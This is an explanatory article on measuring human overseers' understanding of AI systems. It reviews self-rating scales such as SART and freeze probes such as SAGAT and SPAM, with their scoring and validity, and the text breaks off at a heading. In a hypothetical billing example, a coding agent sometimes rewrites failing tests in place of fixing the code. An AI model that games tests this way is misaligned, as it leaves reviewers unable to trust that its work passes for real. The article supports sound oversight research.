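# Measuring whether human overseers of AI understand what they supervise

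## What does an overseer of an AI system need to understand, and why measure it?

An overseer of an AI system is a person assigned to monitor the system or review its work, with the power to stop, correct or reject it. Examples include a programmer who reviews code written by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision), a radiologist who checks what a scan-reading tool has flagged, and an employee of an AI laboratory who monitors what the company's own models do on its internal systems. Employers tend to assume that these people understand what they supervise, and the usual evidence is that the overseers say they do. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have looked for better evidence since the 1980s, and their methods are the natural starting point for testing overseers of AI.

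Software engineering illustrates how much now depends on overseers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned share sale, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (the headline figure in Ducellier, 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed on average over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Reviewers can't read 45 times faster, so either they give each line far less attention than before or something other than a person does much of the checking. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, with people supervising (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

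Experts in other fields are also moving from doing a task to checking an AI system's version of it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists in a workshop 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many went through every answer in turn and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to use what they knew about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly. The study recorded how the work felt to a few people and did not test which approach caught more errors, but it suggests that understanding an AI system helps an overseer who is short of time decide where to look.

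An overseer's approval record is weak evidence of how well they understand what they supervise. Suppose an agent submits 500 changes and 10 of them contain a serious fault. A reviewer who approves all 500 unread makes the right decision 98% of the time. As the agent improves, this reviewer's record improves too, and becomes harder to distinguish from a careful reviewer's.

### The system, the situation and the limits of both

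An overseer may understand, or fail to understand, several different things. Suppose a company charges customers a small sum for each use of a service and asks a coding agent to speed up the billing program. The agent proposes a change to six files, the automated tests pass, and a reviewer has to approve or reject it.

The reviewer needs system knowledge, which is lasting knowledge of what the system can do, where it fails and how to intervene. She might know that this agent sometimes rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the code, and that she can restore the previous version of the program within minutes. She uses this knowledge to review every change the agent submits, but some of it will go out of date if the company replaces the underlying model, which may happen in a few months.

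The reviewer also needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening in the case before her. The old program added up a customer's charges and rounded the total to the nearest cent. The agent's version rounds each charge before adding. For a customer with 200 charges of 0.4 cents, the old program produces a bill of 80 cents and the new one a bill of zero. The reviewer has to see this in the change itself, because she can't infer it from general knowledge of the agent. She could see it while knowing almost nothing about how the agent usually behaves.

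Finally, she needs to know the limits of both. She may never have seen this agent handle currency conversion, and she may have skimmed one of the six files. If she knows about these gaps, she can ask a colleague to look, or run the new program on last month's invoices before it goes live. If she doesn't, approving the change will feel the same to her as approving one she understood completely.

A fatal airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990 illustrates the difference between system knowledge and situation awareness. Nadine Sarter and David Woods discussed it in a paper for Gilson, Garland and Koonce's conference volume, *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*. Before the crash, a pilot put the aircraft into a mode called "open descent" without realising it. In that mode the throttles go to idle, and the automation holds the target speed by pitching the nose and ignores the altitude limits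 that the crew have programmed. A pilot can know how open descent works and still not know that it is on. The aircraft came down short of the runway. Sarter and Woods saw a wider problem behind the crash: early automation changed its behaviour only when an operator told it to, whereas newer systems also change in response to their surroundings or on reaching an intermediate target. A coding agent that picks its own next step puts a similar burden on its overseer to keep track of what it is doing.

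### Endsley's three levels and the objections to them

Most tests of situation awareness rest on a model by Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) treats awareness as something an operator builds up to make decisions, and identifies attention and working memory as the critical limits on it. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* lists the model's three levels as perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their likely future status.

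In the billing case, perception is noticing that the rounding step has moved. Comprehension is working out that small charges now vanish. Projection is predicting that the next billing run will undercharge customers who make many small purchases, and that the accounts will no longer match the record of use. A reviewer can stop at any level. Someone who noticed the moved line but took it for tidying up has perceived the change without comprehending it, and would still get full marks on a test that covered only which lines had changed.

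Endsley's definition places the elements to be perceived "within a volume of time and space", which suits a cockpit better than a code review, where the proposed change stays the same while the reviewer reads it. The definition fits more naturally when an overseer watches an agent at work, because the agent may delete a file or contact another system while the overseer is still reading about the previous step.

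Critics have doubted from the start that "situation awareness" names one thing. Sarter and Woods complained in 1991 that people in aviation used the phrase based on an intuition, and later they called it a label for a variety of mental processes. Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, collected rival definitions in his chapter for Gilson and colleagues. One defines situation awareness as a pilot's knowledge of the surroundings in light of the mission's goals, another as a skill, and another as a "sixth sense". Some of the writers he cited used the term for the process of keeping up with events, and others for the picture that results.

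Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, goes further. He argues that the three-level model treats awareness as a mirror of the world inside one person's head. In practice, he says, people think with their displays, notes and colleagues, so researchers should study the people and tools together. He also objects on ethical grounds. Once "loss of situation awareness" became an accepted cause of accidents, investigators and courts could treat it as a fault in the operator, and at least one operator went to prison after prosecutors argued that he had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness.

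These objections have merit, but they don't undermine much of the case for measuring situation awareness. Even if situation awareness isn't a single thing, a tester can still ask whether a reviewer knows that the new program rounds each charge. If the term does cover several processes, a single total score is hard to interpret, and testers would do better to report perception, comprehension and projection separately. Dekker's point about tools affects which questions are fair. A reviewer doesn't need to memorise information she can find on the screen in a second, so a test that hides the screen measures something different from one that leaves it visible. The ethical complaint is a reason to be careful about who sees an individual's scores and how they use them.

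### Monitoring as the detection of a signal

A more recent framework starts with the overseer's job and works out what the overseer must understand to do it. For *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) brought together psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers, partly in response to European rules that require human oversight of high-risk systems. They define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, appointing an overseer is not enough. They warn that merely having oversight staff can create an illusion of control, and that the staff may then take the blame for failures that began with designers or managers.

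Their framework treats monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea psychologists first developed for judgements such as whether a faint tone is present in noise. The overseer gathers cues until the evidence of a problem seems strong enough to act on. In the billing case, the reviewer can reject a faulty change (a hit), approve a faulty change (a miss), reject a sound change (a false alarm) or approve a sound change. Counting these outcomes separately reveals a reviewer who approves everything, and so has no false alarms but misses all ten faults, or one who rejects everything, and so catches every fault but also blocks every sound change.

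Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available to the overseer, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. If the review tool hides changes to test files, the reviewer will miss a rewritten test however much she knows, and the remedy is a better tool. If the tool shows the rewritten test and she overlooks it, the cause may be the layout, her attention or her training. If she sees it and takes it for routine maintenance, she doesn't know enough about how the agent fails. Anyone who tests overseers' understanding without checking whether the cues were available will blame overseers for flaws in their tools.

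The framework also sets out epistemic requirements, or what an overseer has to know. These cover the system's operating environment, its states, processes and outputs, the associated risks, and the interventions available to the overseer, with their benefits and likely consequences. The list combines system knowledge with situation awareness, and it is broader than most tests of pilots or plant operators because it includes knowing what will happen if the overseer intervenes. Knowledge alone does not make an overseer effective. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose account Faas and colleagues summarise, list four conditions: the power to intervene, "epistemic access" to the relevant facts, control over one's own conduct, which an exhausted overseer lacks, and the intention to do the job properly. A reviewer might therefore score perfectly on a test of understanding but still approve a change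 without checking it properly because they are tired.

What an overseer must know depends on the role. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where an AI tool examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist who reads the scan needs to judge whether the tool is wrong about this patient. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance, and needs to understand patterns over weeks that no single scan would show. Giving both the same questionnaire would test at least one of them on the wrong things.

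### What a good measurement requires

Scoring an overseer's answers requires ground truth, a record of what was in fact the case. For the billing change, the team can get it by running the old and new programs on the same invoices and noting where the results differ. Ground truth is harder to establish for other questions. Hitchcock was uneasy about comparing a controller's picture of the sky with the experimenter's, and gave the example of altitude, which looks like a plain number but can mean height above the ground or above the sea. AI models add another difficulty, because often nobody has an independent record of why a model did what it did. An examiner can ask which files the agent changed, or what the program will now do with a given invoice. But there may be no way to verify an answer about why the agent moved the rounding step, and in that case the question does not belong in a scored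 test.

The central question about any instrument is its validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of what it is named after. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with those from another measure of the same thing. Discriminant validity means that they do not simply reflect something else, such as how busy or confident the overseer felt. Predictive validity means that they predict something that matters later, such as whether the reviewer catches the next faulty change. An instrument can do well on one kind of evidence and badly on another, as when two questionnaires agree closely because both measure confidence.

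An instrument is reliable if it gives much the same result across occasions, questions or scorers when nothing relevant has changed. A reliable instrument is not necessarily valid. If a reviewer rates her own understanding at six out of seven every week, regardless of what she has read, her ratings are perfectly consistent but give no information about how well she understands the code.

Instrument sensitivity is how often an instrument detects a difference in understanding that theory says should be there. If ten experiments each take a useful display away from half of the operators, and a test gives that half lower scores in eight of them, its sensitivity is 80%. The figure depends on the theory as well as the test, since the missing display may have made no difference to what the operators understood in the other two experiments. (In medicine the same word means the share of sick patients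 whom a test identifies.)

Researchers have built three kinds of instrument for measuring understanding. In self-ratings, overseers judge on a scale how well they understand. Probes are questions about the system or the situation that have known correct answers. With performance-based measures, researchers infer understanding from what overseers do, such as whether they catch a fault.

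## What do self-rating scales ask, and how are they scored?

Self-rating scales range from a single question to ten or more. Overseers usually answer at the end of a task, and nobody checks the answers against ground truth.

### The Situation Awareness Rating Technique

The best-known scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Robert Taylor of the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine developed around 1990. Taylor wanted to base it on what aircrew meant by situation awareness. Psychologists gave 15 test aircrew members descriptions of three flights at a time, such as a landing at an unfamiliar airfield in poor weather or a level cruise on autopilot, and asked them to name something important to situation awareness that two of the flights shared and the third lacked. Their answers produced 44 dimensions, which Taylor cut to ten with the help of statistical analysis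 and sorted into three groups. A person rates each dimension from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

| Group | Item | What the person rates |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on attention | Instability | How likely the situation is to change suddenly |
| Demand on attention | Complexity | How many connected parts the situation has |
| Demand on attention | Variability | How many things are changing |
| Supply of attention | Arousal | How alert and ready to act the person is |
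| Supply of attention | Concentration | How much thought the person brings to the situation |
| Supply of attention | Division of attention | How widely the person spreads attention |
| Supply of attention | Spare mental capacity | How much capacity remains for anything new |
| Understanding | Information quantity | How much knowledge the person has received and understood |
| Understanding | Information quality | How good or valuable that knowledge is |
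| Understanding | Familiarity | How much relevant experience the person has |

These items don't mention aircraft, so a code reviewer could fill in the form too, but they also don't cover the specifics of what she reviewed. The reviewer of the billing change could truthfully report that she read a great deal, that the agent's notes were clear and that she has seen many changes like this one. She would then score high on Understanding even if she missed the change in rounding.

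The overall score combines the three groups:

SA = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

If the scorer adds up the items, Understanding and Demand each run from 3 to 21, and Supply, which has four items, runs from 4 to 28. The highest possible score is 21 − (3 − 28) = 46, and the lowest is 3 − (21 − 4) = −14.

Suppose two overseers review the same change, and both report Understanding of 15 and Supply of 20. The first works on a quiet day and reports Demand of 9. The second works while colleagues are altering other parts of the program and reports Demand of 16.

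- First overseer: 15 − (9 − 20) = 26
- Second overseer: 15 − (16 − 20) = 19

The two overseers report the same understanding, but the second scores seven points lower for situation awareness solely because they differ in how demanding they found the work.

### Workload in the score

The SART score includes workload by design, and workload can easily outweigh understanding. The lowest and highest possible scores are 60 points apart, and the Understanding items account for only 18 of those points. Demand and Supply account for the other 42. Someone who reports the least possible understanding of a very easy situation, with attention to spare, scores 3 − (3 − 28) = 28. Someone who reports complete understanding of a very demanding situation, with a Supply of 20, scores 21 − (21 − 20) = 20.

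The Demand items can also raise the score of someone who understands less. A reviewer who sees that the rounding step affects invoices, refunds and the accounts may rate the change as complex, which lowers her score. A colleague who thinks the same change is only tidying up may rate it as simple and score higher.

Taylor included workload deliberately. In a chapter for Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), he argued that a person keeps up with a changing situation by matching attention to it, so awareness should rise when the supply of attention exceeds the demand for it and fall when it doesn't. He also thought it circular to define situation awareness narrowly and then accept only evidence that fits the definition. He reported that the combined score accounted for about 30–40% of the variation in performance in one study. This doesn't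 show that the scale measures awareness, because workload also affects performance, and a scale that measured only workload might predict it too.

Taylor's early data give the formula limited support. He asked 24 Tornado pilots to rate six decisions that were described to them on Demand, Supply and Understanding, and on how much situation awareness each decision involved. Their situation awareness ratings correlated moderately with Understanding (0.42) and almost not at all with Demand (0.04) or Supply (0.08). Among 19 navigators, who rated a different set of decisions, situation awareness correlated with all three. Both groups were judging imagined situations, so the ratings show how aircrew used the words, not how aware they were in flight.

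Later work in nuclear control rooms also separates Demand from the rest of SART. *Revisiting the Brief Nuclear Usability Measure* (Kovesdi, 2024) reproduces an analysis of operators' answers to SART and the NASA Task Load Index, a common workload questionnaire. SART's three Demand items clustered with the questions about mental load, effort and time pressure, while the Supply items clustered with the Understanding items. Studies of what overseers think they understand should therefore report the Understanding ratings separately and treat the total as a mixture of Demand, Supply and Understanding.

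Comparing totals across studies is harder still, because researchers change the form. Taylor's 1995 chapter combines the average rating in each group instead of the sum, which gives a range of −5 to 13. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who monitored autonomous vehicles rated the items on a ten-point scale, and the printed formula adds only three of the four Supply items. Another form, with a citation to Taylor (1989), *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, leaves out Information Quality and has nine items. It also uses the same words to explain Concentration and Division of Attention. A score of 26 has no fixed meaning across these versions, so an employer could not take a pass mark from one study and apply it to staff who filled in another form.

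### Scales that ask about understanding more directly

The Crew Awareness Rating Scale (2000), by Barry McGuinness and a colleague, Foy, instead follows Endsley's three levels. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review of 17 techniques by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes the scale's two sets of four questions. The first set covers how easily people could identify the important elements of the situation, understand them and predict what would happen next, and how well they could identify their goals. The second set covers how much mental effort each of these took. People answer from 1 (ideal) to 4 (worst). Because effort has its own questions, a reviewer can report that she understood a change well but that it took great effort, without one answer cancelling the other.

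Matthews and Beal (2002) adapted this scale into the Mission Awareness Rating Scale for soldiers on field exercises. Soldiers fill it in after the mission, so it needs no simulator and doesn't interrupt them. Salmon and colleagues found only two validation studies for each of these scales, compared with more than ten for SART, and doubted whether either scale measures awareness.

Researchers who need something shorter often use one question for each SART group. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drone fleets, measured Understanding by asking whether the person "had a clear understanding of what was happening in the system" and of how the mission was progressing. A supervisor who followed the drones but had lost track of the mission would have no good way to answer. Kovesdi's Brief Nuclear Usability Measure has one rating for workload and one for situation awareness. An operator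 who gives a low rating then ticks possible causes, such as the display, the procedures or the training, so designers can see what might need fixing.

Single questions are weak evidence on their own. As Schuff, Adel and Vu explain in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), researchers can compare the answers to several questions to estimate how closely each one tracks the thing they want to measure. With one question there is nothing to compare. The question may still be valid, but someone has to show it by other means. The same caution applies to an overseer who simply rates her confidence that she understands a system. (Researchers can also ask for a confidence rating after each answer on a test, which makes it possible to check the confidence against the answers.)

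Researchers studying AI have developed longer scales about the system itself. The Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale measures how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems to its users. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes a nine-item version given to 182 people who used a chatbot. Schuff and colleagues built a six-item scale of perceived predictability, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average rating.

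Schuff and colleagues developed their scale with unusual care. They started with 60 statements, had six experts review them, and asked crowdworkers to paraphrase them. They then had 200 people rate invented classifiers of coloured shapes, varying how consistent the classifiers were and how many examples people saw. Ratings differed significantly for six of the ten pairs of classifiers, and the classifiers in the other four pairs were more alike. So the scale does respond to how a system behaves, at least when the system is simple and the person can see the inconsistency. This does not show that a person with a high score understands an AI agent correctly.

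Explanation satisfaction scales come from research on systems that explain their outputs. They ask how satisfied a user is with an explanation, so they partly rate the explanation and only indirectly measure what the user now knows. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, write that an explanation should persuade people only because they understand how the system works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. A fluent but wrong explanation might persuade users who lack this understanding, and they could still report being satisfied. The review recommends studying what users believe about a system by having them predict its decisions and then interviewing them.

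### Why people use self-ratings

Self-rating scales appeal largely because they take little time and equipment. Salmon and colleagues list SART as needing only pen and paper, with little time to train people or to run it. Tests that stop a task to ask questions usually need a simulator, and someone has to write new questions for each kind of work. Self-ratings filled in afterwards also disturb the work very little, so they can be used for a live military exercise or a real shift. Kovesdi's measure is short because licensed reactor operators have little time for studies, and researchers would rather use it for scenarios and discussion than for questionnaires.

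A general scale can also be used in different jobs without rewriting. Researchers first used SART in cockpits, later applied it to driving and process control, and still use it to check newer methods. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) used it as one of two benchmarks for a model that estimates nuclear operators' awareness. The study found no significant difference between the model's estimates and the operators' SART scores, and treated the two as equivalent. But failing to find a difference doesn't establish that two measures agree, and agreement with SART is useful only to the extent that SART itself measures awareness well.

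A better reason to use self-ratings than convenience is that the feeling of understanding affects what people do next. A reviewer may keep checking a change until she feels that she understands it. Schuff and colleagues make a similar case with a study by Deslauriers and colleagues, who compared students in lectures with students in classes built around exercises. The students who did exercises learned more but felt that they had learned less, and that feeling can turn students against a method that works. A test of learning alone would not have revealed this problem. Although the study concerned motivation in classrooms rather than checking by overseers, it is a good reason to record self-ratings alongside test results. An overseer who rates her understanding highly but answers most questions wrongly is particularly worrying because she may see no need to look further.

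### What a valid self-rating would have to do

The feeling of understanding may be real and worth recording even if it doesn't measure understanding. Salmon and colleagues repeat Endsley's requirements for a measure of situation awareness, which amount to discriminant validity, sensitivity and leaving the operator's awareness unchanged. Ratings given after a task meet the third requirement because they come too late to affect awareness during it, but the first two are harder to meet.

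If self-ratings measure understanding, overseers who rate themselves higher should also answer more questions correctly about the same case. This should hold for the Understanding items alone, because a total that includes workload could match or differ from test results for reasons unrelated to understanding. Ratings should also stay the same when only the workload or the outcome changes. Salmon and colleagues warn that people who rate themselves after a task may be influenced by how well it went and may forget periods when they had lost track. For example, a reviewer might overestimate how well she understood a change she approved because it ran without trouble.

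Ratings should fall when understanding falls, even when the overseer can't notice the loss. This is probably the hardest condition to meet. Michael Vidulich, who worked on measuring pilots' awareness at the US Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory, wrote in a chapter for Garland and Endsley that a pilot may rate his awareness highly just before an enemy he hasn't seen shoots him down. An experimenter could test this in code review by hiding the changes to test files from half of the reviewers without telling them. Those reviewers would know less, so their scores on a valid scale would have to be lower.

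To have predictive validity, the ratings would have to be better than a workload questionnaire at predicting which overseers will catch the next fault. The strength of evidence needed depends on how the ratings are used. If a company asks the same reviewers to rate two review tools, each reviewer needs to use the scale the same way both times. A company that uses ratings to decide who may supervise an agent needs a six to mean the same thing from one person to another, and to reflect enough knowledge for the job.

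## How do probes test what an operator knows in the middle of a task?

Testers can mark answers to probes right or wrong, which they can't do with self-ratings, but they have to choose carefully when to ask. A pilot's picture of an air battle can go out of date in seconds, and a pilot who answers questions after landing already knows how the battle ended. Researchers therefore ask during the task. Some use freeze probes, for which they stop a simulation and hide the displays before asking questions. Others use real-time probes, which they ask while the work continues and the displays stay visible.

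### The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique

Endsley devised the best-known freeze probe, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in the 1980s, and researchers first used it mainly in fighter simulators.

Before writing any questions, testers have to find out what the operator needs to know. In goal-directed task analysis, they interview experienced operators about their goals, work out which decisions each goal requires, and list the information each decision depends on. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) gives the example of an air traffic controller whose goal is to prevent collisions. The controller needs to perceive which aircraft are in the airspace and where they are, comprehend where each pilot intends to go and how the weather affects the flight, and project whether the aircraft's course will cross another's.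 Because the list starts from goals, it can include information that the current displays don't show.

The testers then turn the list into questions, or queries, at each of Endsley's three levels.

| Level | Query for a fighter pilot | Query for an air traffic controller |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is your groundspeed? | Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957? |
| Comprehension | Which enemy aircraft is the greatest threat to you now? | Which aircraft is not following its instructions? |
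| Projection | Which enemy aircraft will come within range first? | Will DAL423 and FDX279 be traffic for each other? |

In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (1999), Durso, Hackworth and colleagues asked experienced controllers the two queries that name flights. "Traffic" here means aircraft that may come too close to each other. The other four queries are illustrations.

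Operators practise first, usually with three to five freezes of the simulation. In the test, the simulation freezes without warning, the screens go blank, and the operators answer as many queries as they can in a fixed time, such as two minutes, before work resumes. Endsley's chapter in Garland and Endsley's volume recommends choosing the moments at random, because operators in earlier studies learned to expect freezes that came at set times or with particular events. As a rule of thumb, the first freeze comes no sooner than three to five minutes into a trial, so that operators have time to form a picture of the situation.

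The queries need to be unpredictable too. There is rarely time to ask them all, so the testers pick some at random from the whole list at each freeze. Suppose they want to evaluate a new fuel display and ask only about fuel. The pilots will soon watch their fuel more closely, and their scores will rise even if the display is no better than the old one. The pilots may also know less about the enemy, but the testers won't find out because they asked only about fuel.

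The simulator records the state of the flight at each freeze, and the testers mark each answer right or wrong against that record. They allow some tolerance for numbers, so a groundspeed answer might count as right if it is within 10 miles per hour of the recorded value. When a computer can't supply the answer to a question about meaning or the near future, an experienced observer who can see everything decides the correct answer. This brings some human judgement into a test that researchers usually call objective. Skipped questions count as wrong, and Endsley encourages operators to guess, since a guess may draw on real experience. An operator who knows nothing will get about half of the two-choice questions right by guessing, so testers should compare scores with that baseline rather than zero.

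The testers analyse each query separately. If a new display raises the share of pilots who know the enemy's position from 60% to 80% but lowers the share who know their fuel from 80% to 60%, the total score doesn't show either change. This takes a lot of data. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per query were enough for each design when the same operators try every design. In a trial with three freezes, ten pilots give 30 answers to a query only if every freeze includes it. If each freeze includes a random half of the queries, the pilots need two trials with each display to give about 30 answers per query.

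### Asking with the displays on

Francis Durso and colleagues argued that knowing where to find a fact, such as an aircraft's call sign, can be part of awareness too. Their alternative to SAGAT, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the displays visible and measures how long the operator takes to answer. An operator who already knows the answer, or where to find it, should respond faster than one who has to search.

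In the 1999 study, 12 air traffic control instructors each ran one 30-minute simulation with SAGAT and another with SPAM. Each simulation included three questions about the present and three about the future. For SPAM, a telephone rang at the controller's desk. The controller picked it up when ready, and the experimenter read a question and started a timer. Controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and another four to answer. Researchers usually treat the delay in picking up as a sign of workload and the delay in answering as a sign of awareness. With the screen in view, the controllers were mostly right, especially about the present, so the number of correct answers was less informative than under SAGAT.

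Durso and colleagues then compared the answers with the number of control actions each controller still had to carry out when the simulation ended. Fewer remaining actions meant more efficient work. Under SAGAT, controllers who knew more about the future had fewer actions left, while those who knew more about the present had more. The four who did well only on questions about the present averaged 24 actions left, compared with eight for the two who did well only on questions about the future. Under SPAM, controllers who were slow to answer questions about the future tended to have more actions left, but response time explained only about 13% of the variation.

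These figures are suggestive at best, because they come from 12 people and a statistical procedure that tries several predictors and keeps the ones that fit. They are consistent with the group's earlier work on chess, in which questions about the current position separated novices from better players, but only questions about what would happen next separated masters from intermediate players. Adding up answers about the present and the future risks combining a sign of strength with a sign of weakness. A test with only questions about the present could rank the less efficient controllers first.

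### Probes for process control

Nuclear plant operators watch many measurements for hours, and the direction in which a measurement is moving often matters more than its exact value. A team at the Halden research centre in Norway adapted SAGAT for this work as the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), which Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe in a chapter for Garland and Endsley. SACRI covers 35 measurements, such as the water level in the pressuriser, a vessel that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure. It has three questions about each: how the value has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will change over the next few minutes. At each freeze, a computer picks 12 of these 105 questions, and operators choose from fixed answers such as "increase", "same" and "decrease".

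SACRI also changed the scoring. In a stable plant most measurements stay the same, so an operator who has stopped paying attention can score well by always answering "same". Collier and Follesø therefore count hits (the operator reports a real drift) and false alarms (the operator reports a drift that didn't happen), and combine them into a measure called A′. Its usual formula, where H is the share of real drifts that the operator reports and F is the share of steady measurements that the operator wrongly calls drifting, is:

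A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F)), when H is larger than F

An A′ of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect discrimination. Suppose four of the 12 measurements have drifted. An operator who answers "same" every time gets eight right, or 67%, but detects no drift, so A′ is 0.5. An operator who reports three of the four drifts and wrongly reports one other has a hit rate (H) of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.125, which gives an A′ of about 0.89.

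In early trials, a licensed Finnish crew outscored unlicensed Halden staff, and scores fell just after something went wrong in the plant, as one would expect. The researchers also stopped a list of alarms from updating for part of a session, which should have left people knowing less. But the three best-qualified participants averaged 0.81 while the list was frozen and 0.62 after it started updating again. Collier and Follesø suggested that the live list might have given them too much to take in. The difference may also have been due to chance, and three people are too few to tell.

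Some of SACRI's questions were vague. Two operators could take "the recent past" to mean different stretches of time. A plant's logs also contain many small movements that no sensible operator would remember. The Process Overview Measure, a later test, has rules for which changes to ask about, based on studies of how operators monitor real plants. A change has to be visible on the displays, large compared with the plant's normal fluctuations, and complete within about three minutes. Process experts decide the correct answers, and they agreed adequately in two experiments in full-scale simulators.

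Questions about the future are hard to score in all these tests, because operators act on their predictions. If an operator correctly expects the water level to fall and opens a valve to stop it, the log will make the prediction look wrong. Testers can let the simulator run on without the operator to see what would have happened, but only at the end of a scenario.

Questions about trends leave out much of what a crew needs to know. An operator might report correctly that the pressuriser level is falling but not realise that the plant has lost its emergency power supply. *Evaluating situation awareness in the control room* presents another Halden test, the Process Awareness and Situation Understanding measure, which asks crews about the main measurements and the status of safety functions and main systems, including coolant and power supplies. In a first trial, crews' grasp of safety functions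 developed differently during a scenario from their grasp of the main measurements, a difference that questions about measurements alone would not have shown.

### How often probes detect a difference

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 243 studies that used SAGAT, SPAM or their variants, partly to estimate each test's sensitivity, or how often it detected a predicted difference. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which reviews 14 earlier reviews, gives more detail on the figures.

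| Test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, 64 studies that used it as intended | 94% |
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% |
| SACRI, four studies | 75% |
| Real-time probes | 73% |
| SPAM | 64% |

To count as using SAGAT as intended, a study had to freeze the scenario, analyse the answers by level or by query, and test enough people. Judging by the percentages, SAGAT detected the predicted difference in about 60 of these 64 studies (94%) and about 70 of the other 88 (80%). Part of that gap probably comes from excluding small studies, which would make almost any test look more sensitive. The 94% is therefore a fair comparison with SPAM's 64% only if the SPAM studies had to pass the same filter. The 85.5% for all 152 SAGAT studies is a safer comparison, and it is still much higher than SPAM's figure.

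These percentages give a study in which a display greatly changed pilots' awareness the same weight as one in which the effect barely reached statistical significance. Analyzing each query separately also gives a study more chances to find an effect by luck. With 20 independent queries and the usual 5% threshold, a display that does nothing has a 64% chance of appearing to change at least one score, unless the researchers correct for this. Researchers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, which would raise the percentages for every test.

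Endsley also has a stake in the answer because she invented SAGAT, and she decided which studies had used it properly. That is no reason to dismiss her review, but its findings have little independent confirmation so far. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also recommends SAGAT as current best practice, but most of its evidence on SAGAT and SPAM comes from Endsley's reviews.

Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. This supports the idea that awareness matters for performance, but it doesn't show which test measures awareness best.

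There is much less evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha for SAGAT ranged from .373 to .723. Alpha approaches 1 when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, and researchers commonly look for at least .70. Among Durso's 12 controllers, scores on SAGAT questions about the present and the future correlated at only .35, which the researchers called poor if both sets of questions measure the same thing. Low agreement between questions is less worrying when they cover separate facts, since a pilot can know the fuel level and lose track of the enemy. Evidence that scores are stable over time would be more informative, but the evidence Endsley cited for this in 1995 came from four people who took part in two sets of trials.

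As with self-ratings, how far the scores can be trusted depends on what they are used for. When an employer compares two displays, errors in individual scores largely cancel out across many people and freezes. They don't cancel out this way when the employer is deciding whether one person is fit to supervise a system. Most of the evidence for SAGAT comes from comparisons between conditions, so it gives little support for setting pass marks for individuals.

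### Does a freeze test memory?

Critics object that SAGAT measures what operators can remember when the screens go blank, which may differ from what they know while working. Durso and colleagues point out that controllers sometimes score surprisingly badly on facts that their displays normally show. Endsley replies that operators in an earlier experiment could still answer five or six minutes into a freeze, so the information doesn't fade before they can report it. Endsley also cites the 2021 review, which found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory.

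The first reply deals with forgetting during the freeze, but not with facts that the operator never tried to remember because they were on the screen. In another experiment, which varied blanking the displays and pausing the task separately, blanking did more harm to answers about particular aircraft than to answers about the general situation. A controller who gives the wrong altitude for one aircraft may therefore have lost track of it or may have relied on the display. A wrong answer about whether two aircraft will come too close is stronger evidence of poor awareness, because the controller usually has to work that out from several facts.

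When the displays stay on, a controller who answers correctly may have found the answer only after hearing the question. SPAM uses response time to distinguish controllers who already knew the answer from those who had to look for it, but busy people also answer slowly, and some people take longer to make sure they are right. Endsley found that SPAM scores often reflected workload as well as awareness. Because operators can delay picking up the telephone, SPAM may also miss the busiest moments, when they are most likely to have lost track of the situation.

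### Do the questions disturb the work?

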